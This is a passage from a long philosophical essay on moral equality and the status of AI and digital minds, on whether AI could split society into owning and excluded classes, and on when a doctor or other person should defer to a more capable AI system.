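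Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, agrees that a range needs a purpose. In *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), he finds one in John Locke, who thought that anyone able to form abstract ideas could work out that God exists and has given us commands. Such a person is God's servant and does not exist for other people's use. A scholar who can also prove theorems has no higher standing in this respect than a farmhand, because the farmhand can already do the reasoning required. This explains why the rest of the scale doesn't matter, but only to someone who shares Locke's belief. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), Waldron relies instead on several capacities, including reason, moral agency and love, considered over a whole life. This account is truer to what people value in one another, but each of these capacities also comes in degrees, so Arneson can repeat his question about each one.

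### Refusing to grade people

Ian Carter replies to Arneson that looking past the range would be disrespectful. He thinks respecting people means treating them as opaque, by attending to them as agents without grading the abilities behind their agency, and he calls this *opacity respect*. In *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, Bennett argues that forcing offenders to undergo brain-altering treatments violates what Carter calls "evaluative abstinence". In a more everyday case, a polling station clerk gives each voter one ballot paper without asking how well she understood the manifestos.

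Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, grants that people have more or less of the underlying abilities, but argues that we can have moral reasons to consider only whether someone falls within the range. In his account, people construct equal status on the basis of this range property, and ought to do so.

Carter's view is hard to apply without some inspection, because someone has to check whether a being reaches the minimum before treating it as opaque. For a new kind of machine, that check could be long and intrusive. His reasoning also risks being circular, if we shouldn't grade people because they are equals and they are equals because we shouldn't grade them. He can avoid this if we owe any agent that restraint for reasons that don't depend on equality. But a critic who doesn't already accept that we owe it will want a further reason.

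Another worry is that opacity respect would rule out ordinary judgements of ability, such as those a hospital has to make about its surgeons. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter answered this by separating two versions of his view. One requires opacity only between the state and its citizens. The other also requires individuals not to grade each other's *basic* capacities for agency, and requires the state to ignore certain less basic ones too. Either version would presumably let the hospital test a surgeon's technique.

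Some philosophers think the search for a shared property is a mistake. Dean, in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, accepts a duty to respect all persons, except perhaps the most despicable, but denies that it must rest on a capacity they all have. A consequentialist, for example, might defend universal respect because it leads to the best outcomes. Equality would then depend on the results, and someone would eventually claim that ranking people works better. Andrea Sangiovanni, as Galeotti (2018) explains, provisionally assumes equality, looks at how people violate it, and asks what is wrong with those violations. His answer involves the damage they do to a person's integral sense of self. On this view, humiliating a slow learner is wrong because of that damage, however intelligent the person doing it is. The approach is harder to apply to people who have little sense of self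 to damage.

### People with severe cognitive disabilities

Some people have disabilities so severe that they will never speak, make a plan or understand a moral rule. Any threshold of reason high enough to exclude dogs seems to exclude these people too. Rawls partly avoided the problem by saying that moral personality was sufficient for equal justice and leaving open whether it was necessary.

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that if a human being's psychological capacities are no higher than those of some animal, nothing in her own nature gives her a higher moral status than that animal. He takes this mostly as a reason to treat animals far better, and he allows that her family has special reasons to care for her. Many people think that a theory with this consequence must be wrong. McMahan challenges them to name a morally relevant difference between her and the animal.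 He thinks species alone can't be that difference, since it is a biological fact much like her race.

The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, has argued with McMahan in print and in person. She objects that philosophers compare people like Sesha with animals without knowing much about their lives, which can include love, humour and a passion for music. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it doesn't refute McMahan's argument about someone who really does lack these things. Kittay's deeper answer is that moral status comes from a person's relationships, above all from being some mother's child, rather than from inner capacities. Being someone's child doesn't depend on intelligence.

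McMahan replies that a relationship gives reasons to the people in it. Kittay has a reason to look after Sesha that a stranger in another country doesn't have, but the stranger still must not harm her. An orphan whom nobody remembers also matters as much as anyone else. Kittay can say that the orphan too is somebody's child, and that anyone who has received a mother's care should recognise what it means for another person to have received it. This argument covers all human beings, but it relies on a general principle about how strangers should treat other people's children, and that principle needs its own defence. If love alone were enough to give something moral status, a man could give it to his chatbot by being devoted to it.

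Other philosophers base moral status on *sentience*, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. On this view, an equally bad toothache matters as much in Sesha as in Newton. A machine that could prove every theorem but felt nothing would have no moral status by this test.

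The test applies equally to a mouse's toothache, so it doesn't yet explain why killing a person is worse than killing a mouse. Peter Singer, the best-known modern defender of equal consideration for animals, says that a being which sees itself as existing over time and plans for its future usually loses more by dying. That sounds right, but it makes the harm of death depend on cognitive capacity again. A person with grander plans might then lose more by dying than a contented person with few plans, and a being that expected to live and plan for a million years might lose most of all.

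One can combine these views by saying that moral personality, sentience and human relationships each give a being a claim on us. The result is untidy, and Arneson could fairly ask why such different grounds should produce *equal* status. But it fits what most people believe about Sesha and Newton better than any single ground does.

### The image of God

A religious believer can say that a person's worth doesn't come from her abilities. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence issued under Pope Francis, says that a person's worth depends on the inherent dignity she has because God created her in his image, not on her skills, cognitive achievements or success. On this view, an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old man all have this dignity in full. The note warns against treating AI and human intelligence as near equivalents, because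 this encourages people to value one another by the work they can do.

Much of the note argues that machines don't really think. It says that AI can perform tasks but lacks "the ability to think", and that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body and relationships. But the claim about dignity doesn't depend on this argument. If God gives people their worth regardless of cognitive achievement, a machine that truly thought, and thought better than any person, would not reduce that worth.

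The account gives no reason to anyone who doesn't believe in God. Even on its own terms, one might wonder whether cleverer people carry more of God's image, since the Vatican calls intelligence an essential aspect of how people are made in that image. The Vatican answers in its note that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature, "whether exercised well or poorly", so a person who can't use it still has that nature.

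McMahan would ask why her status should depend on what is normal for other members of her species. *Enhancing Moral Status?* (National Humanities Center, 2011) gives an example that adds force to his question. Scientists would probably test drugs that improve cognition on other primates before giving them to people. If the drugs worked well enough, the animals could acquire capacities like ours and the rights that go with them, including the right not to be experimented on, so the experiment's success would make it wrong. If that is right, an individual's own capacities can be enough for high status, whatever its species. A believer can accept this and still hold that being human is also enough.

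Leo XIV (2026), Francis's successor, keeps to the same position in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. It places the equal dignity of all human beings among the foundations of the Church's social teaching. In *AI's promise must not come at the cost of human dignity*, Strain (2026) quotes the Pope as writing that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and have no moral conscience. At the encyclical's presentation in Vatican City, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his team had found internal states in its models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, though he admitted he doesn't know what this means. Strain, a Catholic, thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe machines feel. A state can play the role of fear in a system's behaviour without anyone being afraid, so Olah's finding doesn't settle whether machines feel.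 The finding bears on whether machines have moral status, but it doesn't change the moral status of humans.

### Beings of higher status than persons

People raised the question of a superior class of beings about genetics and drugs before they raised it about AI. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan asked whether people who greatly improved their minds might become "post-persons", with a higher status than ours. He doubts it, because he thinks persons have their status through being able to respond to reasons and answer for their actions, and a being either can do this or can't. Someone who always saw the best reason and acted on it would be more admirable than the rest of us, but we already greatly admire some people without giving them extra rights.

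David DeGrazia objects in *Genetic enhancement, post-persons and moral status* (2012) that if one threshold separates persons from mice, a second could separate post-persons from us. He would prefer to drop levels of moral status and consider beings' interests instead. Buchanan's position is stronger than this objection suggests, because accountability gives his threshold a basis that an arbitrary second threshold would lack. Showing that a higher status exists would require identifying an ability that changes what beings can claim from each other as deeply as accountability does.

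Nicholas Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013) argues that we shouldn't expect to be able to name what would give a being higher moral status than people have, because beings who fall short of a status can't adequately describe what it takes to have it. A mouse, for example, has no idea what accountability is. People sacrifice stones for the sake of mice, and mice for the sake of people, so Agar infers by induction that there could be beings for whose sake it would be permissible to sacrifice people.

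This induction is weak because it extends a series of three members, which people drew up with themselves at the top. It also has no natural end, because post-persons could use the same reasoning to suspect that somebody outranks them. And if we can't describe the criteria for a higher status, we can never have good evidence that a particular machine meets them.

Agar's practical conclusion is more convincing than his proof. He thinks it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, because they would have especially weighty needs that other people would have to make sacrifices to meet. Not creating them would deprive no one. One can accept this argument and still think the risk is small. The Spanish conquest also shows that a group can do terrible harm because it believes it has a higher status, even when it doesn't.

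### Digital minds with stronger claims

Suppose a hospital has one dose of painkiller left for two patients. Being a better mathematician would not give one of them a stronger claim to it. Being in worse pain would, because the drug would do her more good. Higher moral status would also strengthen her claim, even if her pain were no worse than the other patient's. Greater intelligence, greater capacity for welfare and higher moral status are therefore separate, and a machine could have any of them without the others.

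*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) distinguishes *super-beneficiaries*, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, from *super-patients*, which have superhuman moral status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks super-patients are possible because the psychological capacities behind our own status could exist to a greater degree. He would multiply the weight of an interest by the status of whoever has it. If a machine's status were three times a person's, a pain of strength 4 in the machine would count as much as a pain of strength 12 in a person. Because the idea of superhuman moral status is controversial, Shulman and Bostrom mostly discuss super-beneficiaries and assume only that a digital mind could be conscious and have at least a person's status.

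Very few of the proposed routes to superhuman welfare depend on intelligence. Software is easy to copy. A digital mind might need less energy than a human body, or run thousands of times faster and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Its designers could leave out the boredom that makes our pleasures fade. They might also make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Natural selection probably did little to favor such pleasures in animals, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds but can't gain as much from one good meal. A digital mind could have all these advantages without being very intelligent. Intelligence matters mainly if knowledge and achievement are part of a good life, as Hurka thinks. A tireless machine could then achieve more by carrying out much longer plans than his model had to cover.

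*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that two ideas are mixed together here. One is that a digital mind might gain more from the same resources than a person does. The other is that digital minds might outnumber people, so a million copies may outweigh one person even if none of them gains more from a meal's worth of resources than a person does. Basic equality doesn't protect people from being outnumbered. If a fund gives each of 8 billion people $10,000 a year and 792 billion digital minds join with equal claims, everyone's share falls to $100, which may be enough to keep a program running but not to feed a child. With one vote each, the digital minds would also hold 99% of the votes.

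People could avoid this by favouring themselves, as states already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that privileging humans over minds of equal moral status might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They endorse the principle that two beings that function the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A better defence is that limits on digital minds need not be prejudice if we would accept similar limits on ourselves. Governments would surely limit births if people could produce a baby every few minutes by feeding garden waste into a machine, and if people could clone themselves at will, governments would stop them from using clones to win elections.

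Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. If value is proportional to resources, this is 99.99% as good for the digital minds as getting everything. It could also be good for humans, provided that digital minds make the world vastly richer. In an economy a million times the size of today's, 0.01% would be a hundred times what all of humanity has now.

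The arithmetic is easier than keeping the agreement, because people would depend on beings who outnumbered and outpaced them and who might later regret its terms. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing most of the new minds to want to uphold the agreement, but they recognise that it may be wrong to shape a mind so that it consents. If parents engineered a child to be content with a ten-thousandth of the family's wealth, her lack of complaint would not show that the division was fair.

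## Would people divide into a first and a second class?

A society can have a first and a second class even if all its members have equal moral status. A Victorian housemaid and her employer could hear in the same church that God valued them equally, then go home to very different lives. People who worry that AI will create such classes may have any of three dividing lines in mind.

If ability divides the classes, the first class consists of people who can still do something that machines can't. If ownership divides them, it consists of those who can live on the income from machines they own or from shares in the companies that run them. If influence over decisions divides them, it consists of those who can affect what governments and large firms do, through votes, strikes, money or office.

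These lines divide people differently. A brilliant young physicist may own nothing, while the heir to a hotel chain may not be very bright. An engineer on a work visa at an AI company can have great ability and several million dollars in shares, but no vote in the country where she lives. A Qatari citizen can live well on the state's gas income but have very little say in how the government spends it. The remedies differ too. Giving everyone shares would change who owns the machines, but it wouldn't make anyone cleverer, and shareholders with tiny stakes don't usually control the company.

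### Young, Harari and Amodei on ability

The British sociologist Michael Young imagined a division by ability in *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire written as a scholarly essay from 2034. Britain has learned to measure merit, which it defines as intelligence plus effort, and gives every job to whoever has the most. This creates a harsher class system than the old one. Schools pick out the clever children of manual workers, so the workers lose the people who would once have led their unions. About a third of adults can't do any job in the ordinary economy, and many become servants to the clever. They can't tell themselves that they never had a chance, because examiners have tested them repeatedly, and in the end they revolt.

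In 2001 Young complained in *The Guardian* that politicians were using his word "meritocracy" as praise. He wrote of the people a meritocracy judges to have no merit, "No underclass has ever been left as morally naked as that." Machines might soften this humiliation. In the Britain Young imagined, a man loses his job to his neighbour's cleverer son. If a machine outdoes the son as well, neither family has much reason to look down on the other.

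In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari described a possible "useless class" of people who would be unemployable, not just unemployed. He argues that modern states looked after ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers and soldiers, and that robots and algorithms could end that need. A small elite might stay important by upgrading their bodies and minds. Harari uses "useless" to mean useless to the economic and political system. A grandmother whom no employer or army wants can still improve her grandson's afternoon, so people in this class could be economically obsolete without being practically obsolete.

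In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), Harari adds that irrelevance is harder to fight than exploitation. Exploited miners can strike because the owner needs their coal, but people whose abilities nobody needs have nothing to withhold, so he worries that they would also lose their say over decisions.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI could create an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass" of people with lower intellectual ability. Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, and people could move to other kinds, as farm workers moved to factories. He thinks AI is instead advancing from lower to higher levels of ability. Anthropic's models went from the level of "a mediocre coder" to that of "a very strong coder", and he sees the same progression starting in white-collar work generally. If this continues,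 AI will displace people of lower ability whatever their occupation, and retraining won't protect them because ability is harder to change than a job. Amodei says at the start of the essay that nothing in it is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

Amodei's evidence about coding compares coders only with other coders. A mediocre programmer is probably better than most people at the kind of reasoning that programming requires, so replacing her doesn't show that AI displaces the least able people in the population. Machines also don't master tasks in order of how hard people find them. They could do research mathematics before they could reliably make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a hospital cleaner's job looks safer for now than a translator's. Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years mostly concerns people with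 degrees.

His conclusion could also hold for another reason. A law graduate who can't find work in a law firm may take a job at a hotel reception desk, and the person who would have had that job may end up without work. Displacement that starts among graduates could then do most harm to the people employers are least likely to hire. That depends on how many jobs remain and whether employers prefer graduates for them.

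Amodei also writes that in the end "AI will be able to do everything". If he is right, ability would separate people only until AI could do everything that the most able of them can. After that, a clever person without property would be in the same position as a dull one.

### Trials of AI at work

Several studies have measured who gains when people work with AI, and in the best known, less skilled workers gained most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their firm introduced an AI assistant. Trained on earlier conversations, including those of the firm's best workers, the assistant suggested questions to ask and ways to explain the answer. According to *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026), productivity rose by 15% overall and by around 30% among less experienced and less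 skilled agents. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents became only a little faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Leigh also describes a randomised experiment in which access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern among consultants. With GPT-4, those who had scored below average improved by 43% and those above average by 17%. But on a problem that the researchers designed to be beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly.

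*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite pattern among 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom received an AI adviser on their phones. With the adviser, owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems. Also, unlike a support agent, who gets help with whatever the customer asks, a business owner has to decide what to ask the AI and whether to follow its advice. People who are bad at running a business may also be bad at making those decisions.

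*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported that the best materials scientists in a large firm nearly doubled their output with AI, which once looked like much stronger evidence that skilled people gain most. In May 2025 MIT, where its author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data. The remaining evidence suggests that AI helps beginners when it supplies what experts know, and helps experts when the user has to judge the output, but rather little evidence supports the second claim.

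It also isn't clear how much the beginners learn. The support agents kept some of their improvement when the assistant was out of service. In an experiment at Anthropic, by contrast, junior engineers who relied on AI weren't much faster and understood their work less well when quizzed on it, according to Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*

In all these studies, a person still did the job. Suppose a new support agent resolves two problems an hour and a veteran resolves three, and an AI assistant raises these figures to 2.6 and 3, shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.4. Then the firm lets the system answer customers by itself, at three problems an hour for a dollar. The remaining gap no longer matters, because neither agent is working, and the money that paid their wages goes to the firm, the system's supplier or the customers. The system also learned its answers partly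 from the veteran, and firms don't usually pay people extra for that.

Leigh similarly concludes that AI may narrow wage gaps between workers and still make society more unequal, because automation raises the return on wealth. He adds that if a few companies own the best models, they could collect something like a toll from the whole economy.

### The permanent underclass

In 1963 the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal used the word "underclass" for Americans whom economic change was making unemployable. Sun, in a *New York Times* essay published on 30 April 2026, also traces the word to the 1960s, when it described factory workers left behind by automation. Sixty years later, people who work in AI revived it as a joke and a warning. The *permanent underclass* would be those who own little when machines replace labour and who could never again rise by working. People in San Francisco tell each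 other that they have a few years to get rich before everyone's position becomes fixed. A 23-year-old founder told Sun that this year might be a person's "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

A wave of redundancies would not by itself create a permanent underclass. Al Bayan's *هل يسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي في ظهور "طبقة اجتماعية" جديدة؟*, an article from Dubai on whether AI will produce a new social class, lists four conditions: low pay, no assets, insecure work and no way up. It points out that the class becomes permanent only when parents pass these conditions on to their children, for instance because they can't pay for schooling or housing. Someone who loses a job and finds another two years later has suffered, but she hasn't joined such a class.

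The argument that such a class would form runs like this:

1. Machines will do all work for less than it costs a person to live.
2. People will then have no income except from property, or from what others give them.
3. Anyone who starts with little property will be unable to acquire more.
4. So people will stay in whatever class they were in when machines took over.

The first premise returns to the question about wages and computing power, and most economists don't expect it to come true soon. The third draws on an argument Thomas Piketty made in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that without strong redistribution wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, thinks this was probably wrong about the past. Tools are worth less when there aren't enough workers to use them, and workers are worth more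 when tools are plentiful, so as owners accumulated capital its return fell and wages rose. But if machines can use the tools, additional capital no longer needs additional workers to be useful. Trammell concludes that Piketty is "probably right about the future".

Without wages, the gap between families with large and small savings would grow. Suppose two families each earn 5% a year on their savings. One has $100,000 and needs $40,000 a year to live, so it has $65,000 after one year and $28,250 after two, and it runs out of money in the third. The other has $10 million, earns $500,000 in the first year, spends $100,000 and saves the remaining $400,000.

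The fourth step, however, assumes that nobody changes the rules, and governments can change who owns things. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, though it is too small to live on. Sun reports that OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies, but that the company did not say which bill it supported. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that displaced workers should become owners of the machines that replaced them, because compensation alone would help only temporarily. If every child received a large enough share at birth, the family with $100,000 would have another income and the third premise would fail. In this respect, Sun is right to call the creation of an underclass "a policy choice".

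Employment data do not yet show a second class forming. Al Bayan found no general jump in unemployment or layoffs by early August 2026 that was clearly attributable to AI. In Persuasion's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor says wages in the lower half of the American distribution have grown fairly strongly since about 2015, though many of the new jobs for people without degrees are insecure. Profits have grown faster than wages, and in *The New Inequality*, Krugman (2026) thinks concentrated ownership is replacing education as the main source of inequality. He adds that it isn't clear how much of the current anger about the economy comes from this.

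Critics attribute the theory's popularity to envy. *Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass* (2026) describes the mood by quoting Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who wrote that roughly 10,000 people from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire, while others on less than $500,000 could work their whole lives and "never get there". Moneywise remarks that it may be hard to feel sorry for someone who earns six figures and is dismayed at not making tens of millions. Such a person envies richer peers but meets none of Al Bayan's four conditions.

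Sun interprets the mood more kindly. She thinks young engineers are projecting their own insecurity, because they automate other people's work and can now see the same happening to theirs. Under either interpretation, we can't judge whether the theory is true from the motives of the people who repeat it. The people most at risk of falling into any underclass would be cleaners and clerks who have never heard the phrase.

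### Rich in wages and in capital

Ability and ownership of capital now overlap more than they once did. Milanovic (2025) describes classical capitalism as a system in which one class owned capital and the other had to sell its labour. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), James Burnham predicted that managers would replace the capitalists as the ruling class and run industry for the state. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) returns to this prediction. An Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Internazionale, 2026), explains that managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists themselves.

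Milanović calls the result *homoploutia*, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth", because the same people are at the top for both wages and income from capital. Yonatan Berman and Milanović measured it for the United States in *Homoploutia* (2020). In 1985 about 17% of adults in the top tenth for capital income were also in the top tenth for labour income, and in 2018 about 30% were. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 10%.

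A surgeon or a corporate lawyer can join this class without an inheritance by saving part of a high salary and building up capital. If AI pushes those salaries down, people who already have capital can live on it, but a newly qualified surgeon or lawyer from a poor family loses the usual way of acquiring it. Inheritance would then matter more, and the ruling class would look less like Young's meritocrats and more like the Victorian gentry.

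How badly this would widen the gap depends on what Milanovic calls compositional inequality, the extent to which rich and poor get their income from different sources. Suppose a rich person has $100,000 a year and a poor person has $10,000. In one country, the rich person lives entirely on capital and the poor person entirely on wages. In another, each gets half from capital and half from wages. If machines doubled all income from capital and halved all wages, the rich person's income would go from 10 times the poor person's to 40 times in the first country, but would stay at 10 times in the second.

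| | Rich person's income | Poor person's income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries, before | $100,000 | $10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Separate sources, after | $200,000 | $5,000 | 40 to 1 |
| Same mix of sources, after | $125,000 | $12,500 | 10 to 1 |

Both countries started out equally unequal, but inequality rose only in the one with separate income sources. The United States falls between the two. Homoploutia, in which the same people have high incomes from both work and capital, doesn't bring it much closer to the country where inequality didn't rise, because it mixes income sources only among the rich.

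### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that the loss of wages could lead to a loss of political influence as well. Their argument goes through several steps:

1. States and firms now get most of their income from what people do, as workers, taxpayers and customers.
2. It therefore pays them to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content, even if the people in charge are selfish.
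3. With AI that can do most or all human work, they could get their income from machines, land and other resources instead.
4. Spending on people would no longer bring much return, so there would be pressure to cut it.
5. People whom nobody needs could not resist the cuts by withholding their work or taxes.

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. In an earlier version, *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago says that AI capable of replacing labour is more like coal or oil than the plough. He says it takes immense wealth to obtain and that a few players will control it. On the Limitless Podcast, he described the curse as a set of incentives and said that neglect isn't guaranteed. Drago and Laine reject the view that this future is inevitable and want technology and democratic institutions that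 keep people economically relevant.

The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it now saves the revenue in a public fund. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that reliance on resources did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists disagree, but few would say that oil determines whether a country is democratic regardless of its existing institutions.

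Pensioners are also a problem for the argument. They do little paid work, yet many rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools. Pensioners vote, and younger people love their parents and expect to grow old. Drago and Laine could answer that today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has yet tried to support almost everyone as it supports pensioners.

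Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that arguments of this kind leave out law and democracy. A government can't simply close the schools when they stop paying for themselves, because statutes, courts and elections constrain it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks incentives determine everything, but it is less effective against Drago and Laine, who fear that these institutions would weaken once ordinary people were no longer needed.

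Amodei shares that fear, and thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. He proposes heavier taxes on the rich, among other measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that people will lose their leverage however society distributes its wealth. People outside a small circle might then be in the Qatari citizen's position, comfortable but without any influence.

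The claim that people must lose their political say when they stop being economically useful seems too strong, since a vote counts as long as officials carry out the result. But human officials have been a safeguard because they can refuse orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but an elite KGB unit refused. A government with machines that never refused would need the consent of fewer people, whether or not people had jobs.

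### Whether the owners would be safe

Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, thinks that owning shares would not keep people out of the underclass, as most who fear it assume it would. He supposes that machines do all mental and physical work better and more cheaply than people. Society then looks like a pyramid, with machines at the base doing the work, the state at the top enforcing property rights, and a thin layer of owners in between. The owners have documents that entitle them to profits for as long as the state honours those documents, but they don't manage anything, fight for anyone or make anything.

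In a serious war, the state might want privately owned factories, and it could seize them. The usual argument against seizure is that people work and invest less if they expect it. Borretti replies that obedient machines would keep working as before under a new owner. He applies the same reasoning to the state, since human ministers and generals are slow and need sleep. He argues that countries that leave more decisions to machines will beat those that leave fewer, until the people in charge have only ceremonial roles.

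Something like Borretti's first step has happened without AI. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the police arrested him in 2003. A state company ended up with the main oilfields of his firm, Yukos, and the wells kept producing oil. But Russian courts were weak, and Borretti admits that his argument depends on the rich having little political power. In the United States, the rich fund election campaigns, and many members of Congress own shares themselves. Borretti's second step also needs constant, deadly competition between states, because a country whose survival isn't at stake can get by with slow ministers.

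If Borretti is right about the owners, the underclass need not be permanent. A state strong enough to take every share in the machines could give the income to everybody. Whether it would do that or keep the income for the generals depends on who controls the state, so the division between owners and everyone else would matter less than the division between people who have a say in the state's decisions and people who don't.

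### Countries that fall behind

Whole countries could also end up in the second class. Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens India and the Philippines, which earn much of their foreign income by selling services. Most of the support agents in *Generative AI at Work* were in the Philippines. The assistant helped beginners there catch up with veterans, but later versions of the technology could let foreign firms do without both. Amodei describes an extreme form of "geographic inequality", in which Silicon Valley becomes an economy of its own and leaves the rest of the world behind.

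Others expect poor countries to gain. The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 2026 calls AI "a lifeline", while other forecasts come close to despair, according to *What will AI do to global inequality*. *AI Has a Labor Problem*, from the website Inequality.org, questions the Bank's optimism because of what has happened to gig workers, and argues that it would be justified only with strong regulation. Both sides may be right about different people. A farmer two days' walk from a doctor could gain a great deal from an AI model's cheap medical advice, while a call-centre worker in the capital loses her job to the same model.

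Redistribution is much harder between countries than within one. Americans can vote to tax AI companies in California and share the money among themselves, but a call-centre worker in Manila has no vote there. Her own government has charged 12% VAT on foreign digital services since June 2025, but the revenue depends on how much Filipinos spend on those services, not on how much foreign firms save by closing their Philippine call centres. The US government would object to a tax on the foreign companies' revenue. Canada dropped one in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and the Philippines has less bargaining power than Canada.

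## When should one defer to a more capable system?

A farmer two days' walk from a doctor can follow an AI model's medical advice or go without. A patient who has both a doctor and a model faces a harder choice when their diagnoses of the lump on her neck differ. Everyone involved wants the correct diagnosis, so the question is which answer is more likely to be right, rather than whose values to follow. That question is separate from who has the right to decide.

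*Deference* means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own because the other is more reliable. *Delegation* goes further, and means letting another agent make a decision and act on it. A doctor defers to an AI model if she accepts its diagnosis over her own but still writes the prescription herself. Her clinic would be delegating if it let the model prescribe.

### The argument and its conditions

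The argument for deference is short:

1. The system is right more often than the doctor about cases of this kind.
2. The doctor wants the correct answer.
3. So when they disagree, she should adopt the system's answer.

People reason this way about thermometers every day. But the argument needs several conditions, and each of them has failed in practice.

One should defer to a more capable system only if it is reliable in the kind of case at hand, and good results elsewhere don't establish that. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a model from the software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

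The system's goal must also match the doctor's. Sánchez describes a program for identifying patients who needed extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program missed many Black patients who needed help. Its spending predictions were accurate, but anyone who deferred to it was using them to judge medical need.

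A person should defer to a more capable system only if nobody is using it to manipulate her. In 2020 the American company Practice Fusion admitted taking money from an opioid maker to add alerts to its medical-records software that steered doctors towards prescribing opioids.

The doctor also needs some way of knowing all this, so somebody has to keep a record of the system's results. The doctors who used Epic's model saw its alarms one patient at a time and couldn't tell from those how many cases it was missing across the hospital. The doctor doesn't have to understand how the system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

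Philosophers disagree about how completely one should defer even when the conditions for deference hold. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that a better judge's belief should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has put all her own reasons aside can't notice when the authority says something outrageous. A doctor who deferred in Zagzebski's way might give ten times the normal dose because of a misplaced decimal point in the recommendation.

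### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and a machine in 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to fail on the cases that she gets wrong. In 100 typical cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

She and the machine disagree in 26 of the 100 cases, and she is right in 8 of those, about 31%. If she knows nothing else about the case, she should go with the machine. Always doing so would make her right 90% of the time, while always knowing which of them was right would raise that to 98%. In the remaining two cases they give the same wrong answer, so comparing answers would not reveal the error.

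Compromise doesn't help. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets 72 + 13 = 85%, which is worse than the machine. What matters is whether she overrules it in the right cases. Let $h$ be the share of those 8 cases in which she overrules the machine, and $f$ the share of the 18 cases in which she wrongly does so. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.90 + 0.08h - 0.18f$$

Overruling the machine improves accuracy only if $h$ is more than 2.25 times $f$, so the value of oversight depends on how well the overseer can tell when the machine is wrong. A doctor who overrules it in three-quarters of the cases where she is right and a quarter of those where she is wrong reaches 91.5% accuracy. If she overrules it in only half of the cases where she is right and still a quarter of those where she is wrong, her accuracy falls to 89.5%. That is slightly worse than the machine alone, even though she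 is twice as likely to overrule it when she should as when she shouldn't.

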